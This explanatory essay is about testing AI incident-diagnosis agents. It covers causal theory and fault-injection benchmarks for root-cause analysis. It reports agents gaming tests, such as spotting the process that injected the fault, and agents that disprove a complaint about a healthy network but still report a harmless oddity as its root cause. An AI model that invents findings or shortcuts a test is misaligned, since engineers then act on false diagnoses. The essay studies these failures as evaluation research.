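# Checking an AI's causal explanation of an event when the true cause is unknown

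## What an AI's causal explanation claims and why it is hard to check

Root cause analysis (RCA) means finding the fault behind an observed problem, such as an online shop that has slowed down or a report that shows the wrong revenue. On-call engineers have long done this by hand, and they now give part of it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a database query, reads the result and chooses the next step. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, actions and tool results in one run. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one such agent, DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents in Amazon's cloud, in Microsoft's Azure and on customers' own machines.

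The engineer gets back a causal explanation, a short account in which one thing went wrong and caused the rest. There is usually no ground truth to check it against, meaning no independent knowledge of the actual cause. The explanation may be fluent and fit everything in the record but still be false.

### Services, telemetry and symptoms

Many large web applications consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Engineers monitor them using telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of software failures for language models, divides telemetry into metrics (numbers over time, such as processor use or response time), logs (text messages about events) and traces (records of which service called which while handling a request). Its 335 failures come with more than 68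 gigabytes of telemetry.

An investigation starts from a symptom, which is the problem that a person or an alarm noticed. The root cause is the fault named as the symptom's origin, and it is often in a different place from the symptom. Xu and colleagues describe how a fault can spread because one service depends on another or because two services run on the same machine. The chain of effects from root cause to symptom is called the propagation path. A service in the middle of that path can appear to be failing badly even though its own code works correctly.

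### The slow checkout

In an invented example, a shop's checkout service calls a payment service, which uses a database shared with several other services. At 14:05 engineers deploy a new version of the payment service. At 14:07 a backup of the database saturates the disk, so every query has to wait. At 14:10 checkout slows and sets off an alert.

An engineer asks an agent why checkout is slow. The agent reads the traces and finds that slow checkouts spend nearly all their time waiting for the payment service. It finds no rise in the number of customers. It then checks recent changes and finds the deployment of a new payment version five minutes before the alert. It answers that the new version contains a slow database query, which holds up checkout, and recommends rolling the version back. The team does so at 14:20. At 14:21 the backup ends and checkout recovers.

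The explanation in that answer is wrong, although every observation in it is correct. The deployment came before the slowdown, the payment service was slow, traffic was normal, and checkout recovered a minute after the rollback. But checkout would still have slowed at 14:10 without the deployment and recovered at 14:21 without the rollback. A symptom can end for reasons unrelated to the fix, even when the recovery looks like confirmation, as it does here. The agent missed evidence against its explanation because it never checked the disk metrics, which showed the saturation, or the other services that use the same database, which were also slow.

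When a system fails, it is reasonable for an AI to suspect a recent change. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who keep services running, recommends checking what last touched the system, because a working system tends to keep working until something changes it. AWS says its DevOps Agent automatically maps incidents to recent code and infrastructure changes. That is probably a good place to start most of the time. But in a busy company, some deployment will have preceded almost any incident, so the timing alone doesn't show that the deployment caused it.

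Coincidences mislead real engineers too. When Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025, its engineers first suspected an attack, a flood of traffic from many machines at once. The cause was an internal file that had doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it (Cloudflare, 2025). According to The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse*, an attack seemed more likely because the company's status page happened to go offline for an unrelated reason as the outage began. The team needed about two and a half hours to find the file.

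### Five claims in one story

The agent's answer about the shop reads like a single statement. It makes at least five claims:

- where the fault lay: in the payment service;
- what kind of fault it was: a slow query in new code;
- how it spread: from the payment service to checkout, which waits for it;
- when it began: at 14:05;
- that the symptom would not have occurred without it: no deployment, no slow checkout.

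Four of these claims are false, and the claim about spread is half true. Checkout was waiting for the payment service, but the agent missed the earlier part of the path, from the backup to the disk to the database.

Researchers already score some of these claims separately. In the OpenRCA benchmark, a root cause consists of a component, a start time and a reason, and a question may ask for one, two or all three. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) use this benchmark in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* and report a partial score alongside the strict one. The partial score gives one point for each correct field, with a tolerance of 60 seconds on the start time. Suppose an agent correctly traced the slow checkout to the database machine at 14:07 but blamed a memory shortage instead of the overloaded disk. Its answer would earn two of the three points, but an engineer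 who acted on it would add memory to the machine.

The path along which a failure spread needs its own check. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a label naming only the final component cannot show whether an agent reasoned from the evidence or got lucky with keywords. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, therefore traced each of 500 failures from service to service and compared these paths with the ones agents reported. Agents often named the right service but got links in the chain wrong or left them out. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an agent can spot a failing service from abnormal telemetry alone, but has to infer which service affected which to draw a link.

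Timing can mislead an agent even when it has the times right. A cause has to come before its effect, but the deployment meets that condition, and a rule that picks the earliest suspicious event would choose it over the backup. Gopal and Krishnan tested an agent that had instructions to favour the anomaly with the earliest onset. When they deleted only that instruction, the number of fully solved cases rose from 11 to 19 of 78, though the comparison rests on a single run. They suspect that the first minutes of a recording often still contain traces of the previous fault, but they did not test this directly.

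The last claim on the list makes the story causal. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020), a paper on finding software bugs, uses a simple definition in which C causes E if and only if E would not occur unless C occurs. Philosophers and computer scientists have more careful definitions, but this one is enough to show that the other claims can be true when the causal claim is false. For example, the new payment version might have contained a slow query so rare that no customer noticed it. An agent could then describe a real fault and get its service, kind and time right, even though checkout would still have slowed without it.

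The same definition also counts too many things as causes. Running a program at all is a cause of its crash, as the debugging paper points out. In the shop, checkout would have stayed fast if the backup had run at night or if the disk had been able to carry both jobs, so the backup's schedule and the disk's capacity both count as causes. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, an essay on accidents, the physician Richard Cook rejects the search for a single root cause. He argues that serious failures need several contributors that produce the accident only jointly, and that picking one out reflects a social need to place blame more than a technical understanding of the failure. Most engineers wouldn't go that far, since somebody has to decide what to fix. But his argument matters for testing, because an answer that names the schedule and one that names the disk's capacity may both be defensible, and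 a grader with one official label will mark one of them wrong.

### Failures of systems and failures of agents

Most research on checking such explanations concerns software systems like the shop. These include data pipelines, chains of programs that turn raw records into reports, which can fail without raising an error. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a benchmark for agents that diagnose pipelines, gives the example of a dashboard that shows $124 million in daily revenue instead of $127 million because an error several steps upstream supplied the previous day's exchange rates. Every program finishes normally and no test fails, so the agent must work backwards from a number that is slightly off.

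The other body of research examines agents' own failed runs to find which step caused the failure. *DeFA* (2026), a method for doing this, includes an example in which a team of agents works on a question about films. One agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses that table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the team gives its final count at step 19. The count is wrong. Both the method and the benchmark's official label place the error at step 16, three steps before the wrong number appears.

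The claims carry over with small changes. "Where" and "when" become a step and the agent that took it, the kind of fault becomes a kind of mistake, and the path runs through the later steps that relied on the mistaken one. The claim of dependence becomes part of the definition of a decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned failure into success. Several steps in one run can meet that condition, and the paper follows its benchmark in choosing the earliest. That choice is also a convention, since someone else could reasonably blame the last step at which the run could still have been saved.

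### Why the true cause is usually unknown

A programmer can check code by compiling it and running tests, but Kwok and colleagues observe that a diagnosis has no such built-in check. Engineers also can't rerun the exact incident without the suspected cause to see whether the failure still happens, because the incident occurred once, under a particular load and in a particular state. In the shop, nobody can return to 14:05 and skip the deployment. According to Google's chapter, engineers can often find only "probable causal factors" in a live system, because several factors may act together and because reproducing the failure may mean more downtime for customers.

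The records are also incomplete. Google illustrates this with an incident in which an application on its App Engine platform became almost ten times slower. A developer noticed that one type of database call had risen along with the delay, which suggested a missing index. Engineers dropped this theory when they saw that images, which the application did not fetch from that database, had slowed too. The traces showed a gap of about 250 milliseconds near the start of each request, but the tracing tool recorded only calls between services, and the application made none during the gap. No investigator, human or machine, could have established the cause from the telemetry that existed when the slowdown was reported. After adding new measurements, the developers found that a security scan had set off an old bug that created thousands of access-control entries, and the application then checked every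 one of them on each request.

Checking an explanation against a company's official account of the incident has limits, because the people who wrote that account also inferred the cause, often from the same telemetry. When Xu and colleagues assembled OpenRCA from earlier competition data, they found wrong root-cause labels, inconsistent failure times and reasons that did not match the failures. Three experienced engineers checked 412 records by hand and removed 77, nearly a fifth, because the telemetry was missing, pointed to no cause or pointed to a different cause from the label. This improved the dataset, but it establishes only that the remaining 335 labels agree with what engineers can infer from the data. An explanation like the agent's account of the checkout might well pass the same check if the disk metrics had been lost. Cook adds that people who know how an event ended find the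 warning signs more obvious than they were at the time, which biases any account written afterwards.

The official account of an agent's run is a label that a person has put on a step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes these labels as costly and often ambiguous, because a run may have hundreds of steps and recognising the decisive one can take expertise in the task.

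### Tests that can stand in for an answer key

Researchers and engineers have five main ways of testing an explanation without a ready-made answer. One is to plant a fault and test the agent on the resulting incident. They then have to use its record on planted faults to judge how well it would explain unplanned incidents. The other four methods can also test an explanation of a real event, if the necessary records or a copy of the system exist.

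| Test | What the tester does | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Causes a chosen fault on purpose and asks the agent to explain the symptom | Where, what kind and when; also how it spread, if the tester traces the path |
| Evidence audit | Compares the explanation with the records that the agent opened | Whether the agent had grounds for its account of where, what kind, how it spread and when |
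| Replay | Restores an earlier state, changes one thing and lets events continue | Whether the symptom would have occurred anyway; in agent runs, also which step was decisive |
| Repair | Fixes the named fault and watches the symptom | Whether the symptom depended on the fault; indirectly, where the fault lay |
| Review | Has people or another language model judge the explanation | All five claims, as far as the reviewer can judge them from the record |

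## The theory of what makes a causal explanation true

"Backups slow databases down" is a claim about what generally happens, while "the backup at 14:07 slowed checkout" is about a single occasion, and philosophers call it a claim of actual causation. An explanation of an incident is a claim of actual causation, so showing that such faults usually have such effects is not enough to confirm it. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, although hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one.

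### The but-for test

The simple definition of a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. Lawyers call this the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Hume stated a version of it in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory on it in 1973. In the checkout incident, the deployment fails the test and the backup passes. The slowness of the payment service also passes, even though the backup caused it, so an event can pass the test without being the original cause.

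Lewis added the rule that when we imagine an event missing, we keep everything before it as it was. This matters when one fault has two effects, as when the saturated disk slowed both payments and the other services on the same database. Under this rule, if those other services had been fast, the disk would still have been saturated and checkout would still have been slow. Lewis ruled out backtracking, which here means reasoning that if the other services had been fast, the disk must have been idle, so checkout would have been fast too. That reasoning would make the other services a cause of the slow checkout. An agent that sees two services slow down together and blames one for the other may be making this mistake.

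### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model turns the imagining into a calculation. It consists of variables and of equations that determine some of them from others. For the checkout incident, let each variable be 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not: B for the backup, V for the new payment version, D for a saturated disk, S for a slow payment service and C for a slow checkout. B and V are both 1, and the equations are:

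- D := B
- S := D
- C := S

The sign := means the right side determines the left, not the other way round. V is in none of the equations because the new version had no effect on the slowdown.

We can find out what would have happened without the backup by setting B to 0 and recomputing, which makes D, S and C all 0. Setting V to 0 instead leaves C at 1. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who gave these models their current form, writes the first intervention as do(B = 0). The do-operation deletes the equation for the variable being set, if it has one, and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* describes this as removing the arrow that points to the variable in a causal diagram.

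Observing a variable's value supports different inferences from setting that value. An engineer who sees that the payment service is fast can infer from these equations that the disk is not saturated. If she makes the service fast herself by having it return stored answers, the disk stays as busy as it was. Statisticians write the probability of a saturated disk as P(D | S = 0) in the first case and P(D | do(S = 0)) in the second. Ordinary telemetry mostly supports claims about the first probability.

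The agent's wrong explanation amounts to a rival model in which S := V. That model also produces a slow checkout at 14:10, because V and D were both 1. The two models differ on what would have happened if engineers had cancelled the backup or skipped the deployment.

The calculation assumes that someone can override one equation without disturbing the rest, a property philosophers call modularity. Real interventions often change more than one thing. For example, rolling back a version may also restart the service and clear a queue of waiting requests, and checkout could then recover because of the restart.

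### When one fault pre-empts another

Suppose the shop's scheduler allows only one heavy database job at a time, and a monthly report is next in line. If the backup had not run at 14:07, the report would have started then and saturated the disk just as badly. The backup now fails the but-for test, because checkout would have slowed without it. But the backup still slowed checkout, and the report never ran. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Nearly all of them count the pre-empting event, here the backup, as a cause, though the encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation names two who don't.

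The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Under this modified definition, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if one holds them at the values they actually had and changes X, the outcome does not happen.
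3. No smaller part of X would do. This stops "the backup ran and somebody sneezed" from counting as a cause.

When the set is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. To handle the waiting report, the model needs two more variables. R is 1 because the report was in line, and J represents whether it ran. The equations become J := R and not B, and D := B or J. If we hold J at its actual value of 0 and set B to 0, nothing saturates the disk and checkout stays fast, so the backup is a cause. Setting R to 0 leaves checkout slow, whatever else we hold fixed, because the backup still runs, so the waiting report is not a cause.

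The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed an investigator to set the other variables to values they never had, as in a world with no report in line. Both versions needed an extra condition to limit this freedom, and the 2001 condition failed. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with a different gun. A's loading of B's gun counted as a cause of the death under the 2001 definition.

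The verdict on the backup also depends on including J in the model, because without J the backup and the report look interchangeable. The checker therefore needs a record of whether the report ran.

An engineer who wants to know whether cancelling the backup would have saved checkout should use the but-for test, which shows that it would not have. Writing up what happened requires knowing which job slowed checkout, and for that the engineer should use the modified definition, which identifies the backup.

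### Two sufficient faults at once

If both jobs run at once, with the backup writing 100 megabytes a second and the report writing 60, which job caused the saturation depends on how fast the disk can write and on the definition of causation. The arithmetic is the same as in Halpern's example of two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river.

| Load that saturates the disk | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 definitions | Modified definition |
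|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Both jobs | Both jobs | Both jobs |
| 80 | The backup | The backup; the report too, if the backup could have run at certain lower speeds | The backup |
| 50 | Neither job | Each job | The two together, neither alone |

The last row is a case of overdetermination, in which each of two faults was enough to saturate the disk. The but-for test counts neither fault as a cause, so it must be incomplete, since the disk did not saturate by itself. Under Halpern's modified definition, the pair is a cause and each fault is "part of a cause". Andreas and Günther (2022) start from a model with no information about which events occurred, add one event that did occur, and check whether the equations then produce the outcome. Under their definition, each fault is a cause in its own right. Lewis thought that cases like this shouldn't decide between theories, because people have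 no clear judgement about them.

Halpern says the right answer for the middle row isn't clear either, and notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause. Companies often face the same question when several teams share a machine and one of them uses most of it.

Halpern also proves that if a single event passes the but-for test, all three versions of the definition count it as a cause. A checker who finds that the symptom would not have occurred without the fault can therefore be fairly confident that the fault was a cause. A fault that fails the test may still be a cause, because it may have pre-empted another fault or acted alongside one. For example, anyone who removed the two jobs in the last row one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

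### Missing alerts and other omissions

Suppose the shop had no alert on disk load, and an alert would have led an engineer to pause the backup at 14:08, before checkout slowed. The missing alert passes the but-for test, so it is also a cause under all the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

Too many absences pass the counterfactual test. Checkout would also have stayed fast if the head of the disk's manufacturer had phoned with a warning. The encyclopedia's entry on counterfactual theories has a standard example in which a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers. The flowers would have lived if either had watered them, but many people blame only the gardener. Some philosophers, such as David Armstrong, deny that an absence can cause anything. Lewis accepted the Queen's omission as a cause but argued that it isn't worth mentioning in most conversations. Others include what is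 normal or expected in the definition of a cause, so the gardener's neglect counts because watering was his job.

Halpern also uses normality to explain how people assign credit for a good outcome. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The simplest equation for survival (no poison, or an antidote) has the same form as the equation for an outage that either of two faults could cause alone. Most people would call each fault a cause of the outage but deny that the antidote saved the drinker. Even the modified definition makes the antidote part of a cause, and Halpern removes it by ranking some imagined situations as less normal than others. Critics doubt that anyone can define "normal" precisely enough to do this. I expect this to be easier inside a company, where a written rule may require a disk alert on every database,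 but the verdict then depends on the rule as well as the telemetry.

### The probability of necessity

Engineers rarely have equations they can trust, but they may have counts of how often failures follow changes. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the chance that the event would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. Write x for an hour with a change, x' for an hour without one, y for a failure and y' for no failure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper written in 2000, derive the tightest possible limits on PN for a cause that is unconfounded. In this setting, that means that the hours with a change would have failed as often as the other hours if nobody had made the change. The limits are:

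- at the least, max(0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')) / P(y|x)
- at the most, min(P(y|x), P(y'|x')) / P(y|x)

Suppose failures occur in 60% of hours with a change and 20% of hours without one. PN is then between (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.67, and 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. Out of 100 hours with a change, 60 had failures, and 20 would have had failures without the changes. If those 20 are all among the 60, the changes were necessary for the other 40 failures, which is two thirds of the 60. But a change can also prevent a failure, so the 20 might instead all be among the 40 hours that went well, and then the changes were necessary for all 60 failures. If changes never prevent failures, PN equals the lower limit.

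A shop with these figures would have good reason to suspect the deployment at 14:05, but it would be wrong. PN in this form considers only that a change and a failure both occurred. It leaves out the disk metrics, which are evidence about this particular hour and point to a different cause.

Confounding loosens the limits on PN. For instance, teams might deploy mostly in busy hours, which fail more often anyway. Tian and Pearl show that if confounding is possible and the only evidence is records, PN can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In the example, all of the failures in hours with a change might have happened without it, or none might have.

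An experiment can narrow the range again. Suppose half of all hours have a change, and the company bans changes in randomly chosen hours and finds that 35% of those hours fail. In 100 ordinary hours, the 50 without a change produce 10 failures and the 50 with a change produce 30. Without any changes, the 100 hours would have produced 35 failures, so 25 of them would have come from the hours that had a change. At least 5 of the 30 failures therefore needed the change. At most 25 did, because only 25 of those 50 hours would have avoided failure without it. PN is therefore between 0.17 and 0.83. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits by also measuring the confounder, which here would mean comparing busy hours with other busy hours.

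### When the record cannot decide

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if any two models that agree on the available data also give the same value for that quantity. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the formal definition. If two models match the data but give different values, analyzing those data cannot show which is correct.

Suppose the shop's deployment tool always backs up the database when it installs a new version, and nobody runs a backup at any other time. Checkout slows after every deployment. One model attributes the slowdown to the new code, and the other attributes it to the backup. If the telemetry doesn't cover the disk or the queries, both models predict the same record, so another year of logs would not show which is right. A single deployment with the backup switched off could.

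*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method that learns only from observations has a worst-case error of at least half the largest disagreement about interventions between two models that fit those observations. More data can't reduce this minimum if the situations that would distinguish the two models never occur. The researchers also trained image classifiers on pictures of digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same sort, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases.

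Their remedy is to choose an intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, discard the models that predicted wrongly, and repeat until the remaining models predict the same result for every permitted intervention. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee holds only if the true model was among the original candidates. In a test where every candidate relied on a part of the network that the network bypassed, the guarantees could fail without warning, and 20 random checks exposed 69% of the failures. An agent that carefully eliminates all but one of its hypotheses runs the same risk if it never considered the backup.

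Records are still useful when combined with assumptions about causes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the general theorem that causal conclusions cannot be drawn from observations without assumptions, or "no causes in, no causes out". Engineers have many well-founded assumptions because they can read the source code and know which service calls which. In the original incident, the disk metrics, together with the knowledge that queries wait for the disk, would have been strong evidence that the backup was the cause.

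### Whether failures have a root cause

An event may have no single root cause, even in a complete and correct model. The backup's schedule, the disk's capacity and the missing alert can all pass the but-for test, and the Halpern-Pearl definition does not rank them.

Safety researchers have made this point about real accidents for decades. Cook argues against a single root cause, starting from the fact that every complex system contains many small flaws, which its defences normally keep from doing harm. *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), an essay on running large websites, endorses his view and cites Erik Hollnagel and other like-minded safety researchers. The essay suggests that engineers settle on one cause partly because they are uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want the investigation to end, and partly because the whole failure is too complex to keep in mind.

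The usual reply is that operators need to know where to act. In Tian and Pearl's description of troubleshooting, someone observes an undesirable effect and wants to predict whether changing a suspected condition would remedy it. On this view, the root cause is the contributor most worth changing, which depends on who is asking. At 14:10 the on-call engineer should pause the backup, but a month later the team that buys hardware may reasonably say that the problem was the disk.

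Cook also thinks that blocking the last event in the chain does little for safety, because the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing and the same accident is unlikely to happen twice. The added safeguards also make the system more complicated. This seems a better argument against stopping at one repair than against naming causes. Some events are likely to recur, such as the slowdown at a shop that runs the same backup every day at 14:07.

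The theory supports Cook's narrower point that the facts alone don't single out one root cause. It doesn't make every answer equally good, because the deployment didn't contribute in any sense. A fair grader would therefore accept any contributor the evidence supports, or tell the agent which one to look for, such as the earliest fault the on-call team could have reversed.

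## Experiments with planted faults

When nobody knows why checkout slowed at 14:10, nobody can mark the agent's answer right or wrong. But an engineer can build a copy of the shop, deliberately start a heavy backup in it, and ask the agent why checkout is slow. Engineers call this fault injection. A benchmark is a collection of such cases with a fixed way to score the answers.

Injecting a fault into a running system is a do-operation. The experimenter sets the fault herself and picks the moment without regard to traffic or deployments, so nothing else should regularly coincide with it. If checkout slows after nearly every injected backup and rarely otherwise, the backup is a cause of the slowdown.

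### Building a case

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, planted faults in Train Ticket, an open-source imitation of a ticket-booking site with 50 services. Their benchmark goes by the name RCABench. They made each case in six steps:

1. They ran the site under load. A program acted as the customers and varied how they booked, with 36 combinations of passenger, seat and insurance steps alone. After a four-minute warm-up, they recorded four minutes of normal operation.
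2. They injected a fault. A tool called ChaosMesh can kill a service, delay its network messages, use up its processor or make a function return the wrong value. The researchers drew the details at random within each category of fault.
3. They recorded another four minutes of metrics, logs and traces.
4. They checked that customers would notice. Software looked for a statistically significant fall in the share of successful requests, or for unusually long response times, and discarded the case if it found neither.
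5. They took the label from the settings of the injection, which gave the type of fault, the service and sometimes the exact function.
6. They gave the telemetry, without the label, to the method under test and compared its answer with the label.

After each injection they reinstalled the whole site, so that one fault could not affect the next case.

The fourth step removed the 84.4% of the 9,152 injections that had no effect customers would notice, which left 1,430 cases covering 25 types of fault. A benchmark without this check would label many faults that had no visible effect. Almost all attempts to overload a processor or fill memory failed, because a mild overload changed nothing and a severe one led the operating system to stop the process causing it. Many faults inside the code were in functions that the simulated customers never used. By contrast, cutting off web requests between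 services caused a visible failure every time.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the check discards faults whose effects are real but subtle. The check could also accept a case by chance, if requests failed during those four minutes for some other reason. Running the same eight minutes with no injection would show how often that happens. The researchers removed one source of such errors before injecting any faults, by fixing several Train Ticket services that had too little memory and slowed down unpredictably under load. Otherwise they might have attributed one of these slowdowns to the injected fault, which is the mistake the shop's agent made about the deployment.

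Experimenters must also take care to hide the answer from the AI. For example, ChaosMesh overloads a processor by starting a separate process that competes for it. An agent that can run commands on the machine might find that process, recognise that ChaosMesh started it, and give the correct answer without any diagnosis.

### Scoring the answer

Many diagnostic methods return a ranked list of suspects. Acc@k, which some papers call Top@k, is the share of cases in which the true cause is among the first k:

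Acc@k = (cases in which the true cause ranks k or higher) / (all cases)

If the true cause ranks first, second, third and ninth across four cases, Acc@1 is 0.25 and Acc@3 is 0.75. An agent that gives a single explanation, like the one in the shop, can only be scored on Acc@1.

A method's measured accuracy can depend heavily on k, the number of top-ranked suspects considered. When Fang and colleagues cut off web requests, one method ranked the faulty service first in 13% of cases and in the top five in 93%. Whether that is useful depends on how long an engineer needs to check each suspected service.

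A larger k also makes guessing more successful, since ranking n suspects at random gives an average Acc@k of k/n. Gopal and Krishnan tested several older algorithms that try to infer causes from statistics, on cases that typically had about 11 suspects. One algorithm had an Acc@5 of 52.9%, lower than the 54.6% expected from random ranking.

Acc@k usually scores only the predicted location of the fault. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also labels the path from the fault to the symptom, and *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also scores the investigation process.

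### The loudest service

Before building their own benchmark, Fang and colleagues tested whether the older ones required any causal reasoning. They wrote a simple rule, SimpleRCA, that counts each service's alerts and picks the service with the most as the cause. A service gets an alert when one of its metrics leaves its normal range, when its response time reaches a multiple of normal, or when its logs contain unusually many words such as ERROR. They compared SimpleRCA's Acc@1 with the best published result they could find for each dataset.

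| Dataset | Published method | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| RCAEval (average of six sets) | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Nezha, Train Ticket | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Eadro, SocialNetwork | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| AIOps Challenge 2021 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The comparison in the first row favours the rule, because the published method there, BARO, reads only metrics, while the rule also reads logs and traces. BARO also ranked the right service among its top three suspects in at least 82% of cases on each of the six sets. But the rule uses no information about which services depend on which, so it should not come near specialised methods on any of these datasets, and it came near or beat them on most.

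Fang and colleagues sorted 737 of the cases by where the symptoms appeared. In 68%, only the faulty service had strong symptoms, and in another 18%, no service did. Only 14% had stronger symptoms somewhere other than the faulty service, as in the shop, where a disk on another machine made the payment service look slow. An agent could therefore do well on these datasets by always blaming whatever looks worst, even though it would wrongly blame the payment service in the shop.

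Their own benchmark has more traffic and longer chains of calls between services. The 11 published methods they tested on it averaged an Acc@1 of 0.21, and the best, MicroRCA, reached 0.37. The simple rule scored 0.28, well below its scores on most older datasets but higher than seven of the 11 methods. The rule's Acc@5 of 0.80 was the highest. The faulty service was usually among the five with the strongest symptoms, though often not first. The 11 methods are statistical and machine-learning algorithms. Agents based on language models scored far higher on the same benchmark in 2026.

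A benchmark can be hard without being a good test of the methods. Almost every method failed completely when the fault was a wrong clock or a random error in looking up network addresses. Fang and colleagues suspect that the telemetry may not have contained enough information. They had also deliberately left some components, such as databases, unmonitored, because real companies have such gaps. Their check on user impact confirmed that there was a symptom to explain, but nobody checked that the telemetry could reveal its cause. Wrong answers in these cases may be due more to the telemetry than to the method.

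### OpenRCA and its scores in 2026

Xu and colleagues built the first version of OpenRCA to test language models on such questions. They took data from the AIOps Challenge, a yearly competition in automated operations, and kept three systems: a telecom company's databases, a bank and an online market. They cut the initial 1,753 failure records to 335 by thinning out the larger sets and having engineers check the labels.

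Each question specifies a half-hour window, and an answer scores one point if everything requested is correct and zero otherwise. The best result in 2025 was 11.34%, from an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and run code on the telemetry. No model solved any question that asked for the component, the reason and the start time together.

Under this strict rule, an answer can still earn the point when its reason is wrong. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the agent blamed a server called Tomcat01 for losing network packets. The labeled cause was slow network traffic on the same server. The answer earned the point because the question asked only for the component.

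Scores have since risen well above the original 11%. Gopal and Krishnan ran the same agent design with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and their figures for the three systems add up to 74 of 335 cases, or 22%. They also cite RCAFlow, which uses DeepSeek-V3 and follows written troubleshooting procedures. Its published results amount to about 39%. LLM Stats lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark of Xu and colleagues. These scores come from different models with different amounts of help, so they can't be used to rank the systems, and newer models exist.

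Scores on other tests from 2026 vary widely. The best model scored 47% on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, which uses incidents in Kubernetes, a common system for running services. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% in October 2026 on Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, which is unrelated to Fang and colleagues' benchmark.

Edge Delta's test is close to the checkout story. A service fails after dozens of code changes, and the model has to find the change that caused the failure without blaming a harmless deployment that landed just before it failed. But one of the changes is always at fault in the test, and none was in the checkout story. A model that always picks the most suspicious change could therefore get a perfect score on the test, yet it would wrongly blame the 14:05 deployment in the checkout story.

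A single overall score also hides differences between systems and between types of fault. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems. They object that engineers often read the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. In Fang and colleagues' results, a method called ShapleyIQ was almost perfect at finding delayed web requests but poor at finding many other faults.

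### When nothing is wrong

All of these tests assume that something broke. Real investigations often start with a complaint from a user, who may be wrong about the cause or about whether there is a problem. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such complaints in 200 scenarios on eight emulated computer networks, in which real networking software runs on simulated machines. The researchers injected a fault in 128 scenarios and ran commands to confirm that it had taken effect. In the other 72, they confirmed that the network was healthy.

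Three agents each received a written ticket and 22 tools for inspecting the network. One was Anthropic's Claude Code. Another, SADE, used the same model with written playbooks for different families of faults. The third ran GPT-5 in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. A judge model compared each answer with the truth, giving up to 0.7 for the diagnosis and up to 0.3 for the explanation.

| What the ticket does | Scenarios | Mean score |
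|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | 80 | 0.93 |
| Blames the wrong device for a real fault | 24 | 0.96 |
| Gives the wrong cause of a real fault | 24 | 0.91 |
| Reports a fault that does not exist | 72 | 0.82 |

Users' wrong suggestions about a real fault did almost no harm, because the agents dropped them once they found evidence of the fault, such as a stopped program or a missing route. The agents did worse on healthy networks, where SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it finished, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%.

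Tseng and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that the agents had usually disproved the complaint correctly, but then kept looking until they found some harmless oddity that could serve as a root cause. SADE's playbooks seem to have led it to more of these oddities. Its reasoning on the healthy networks also scored highest of the three, so an agent can investigate methodically and report real observations, yet still invent the fault.

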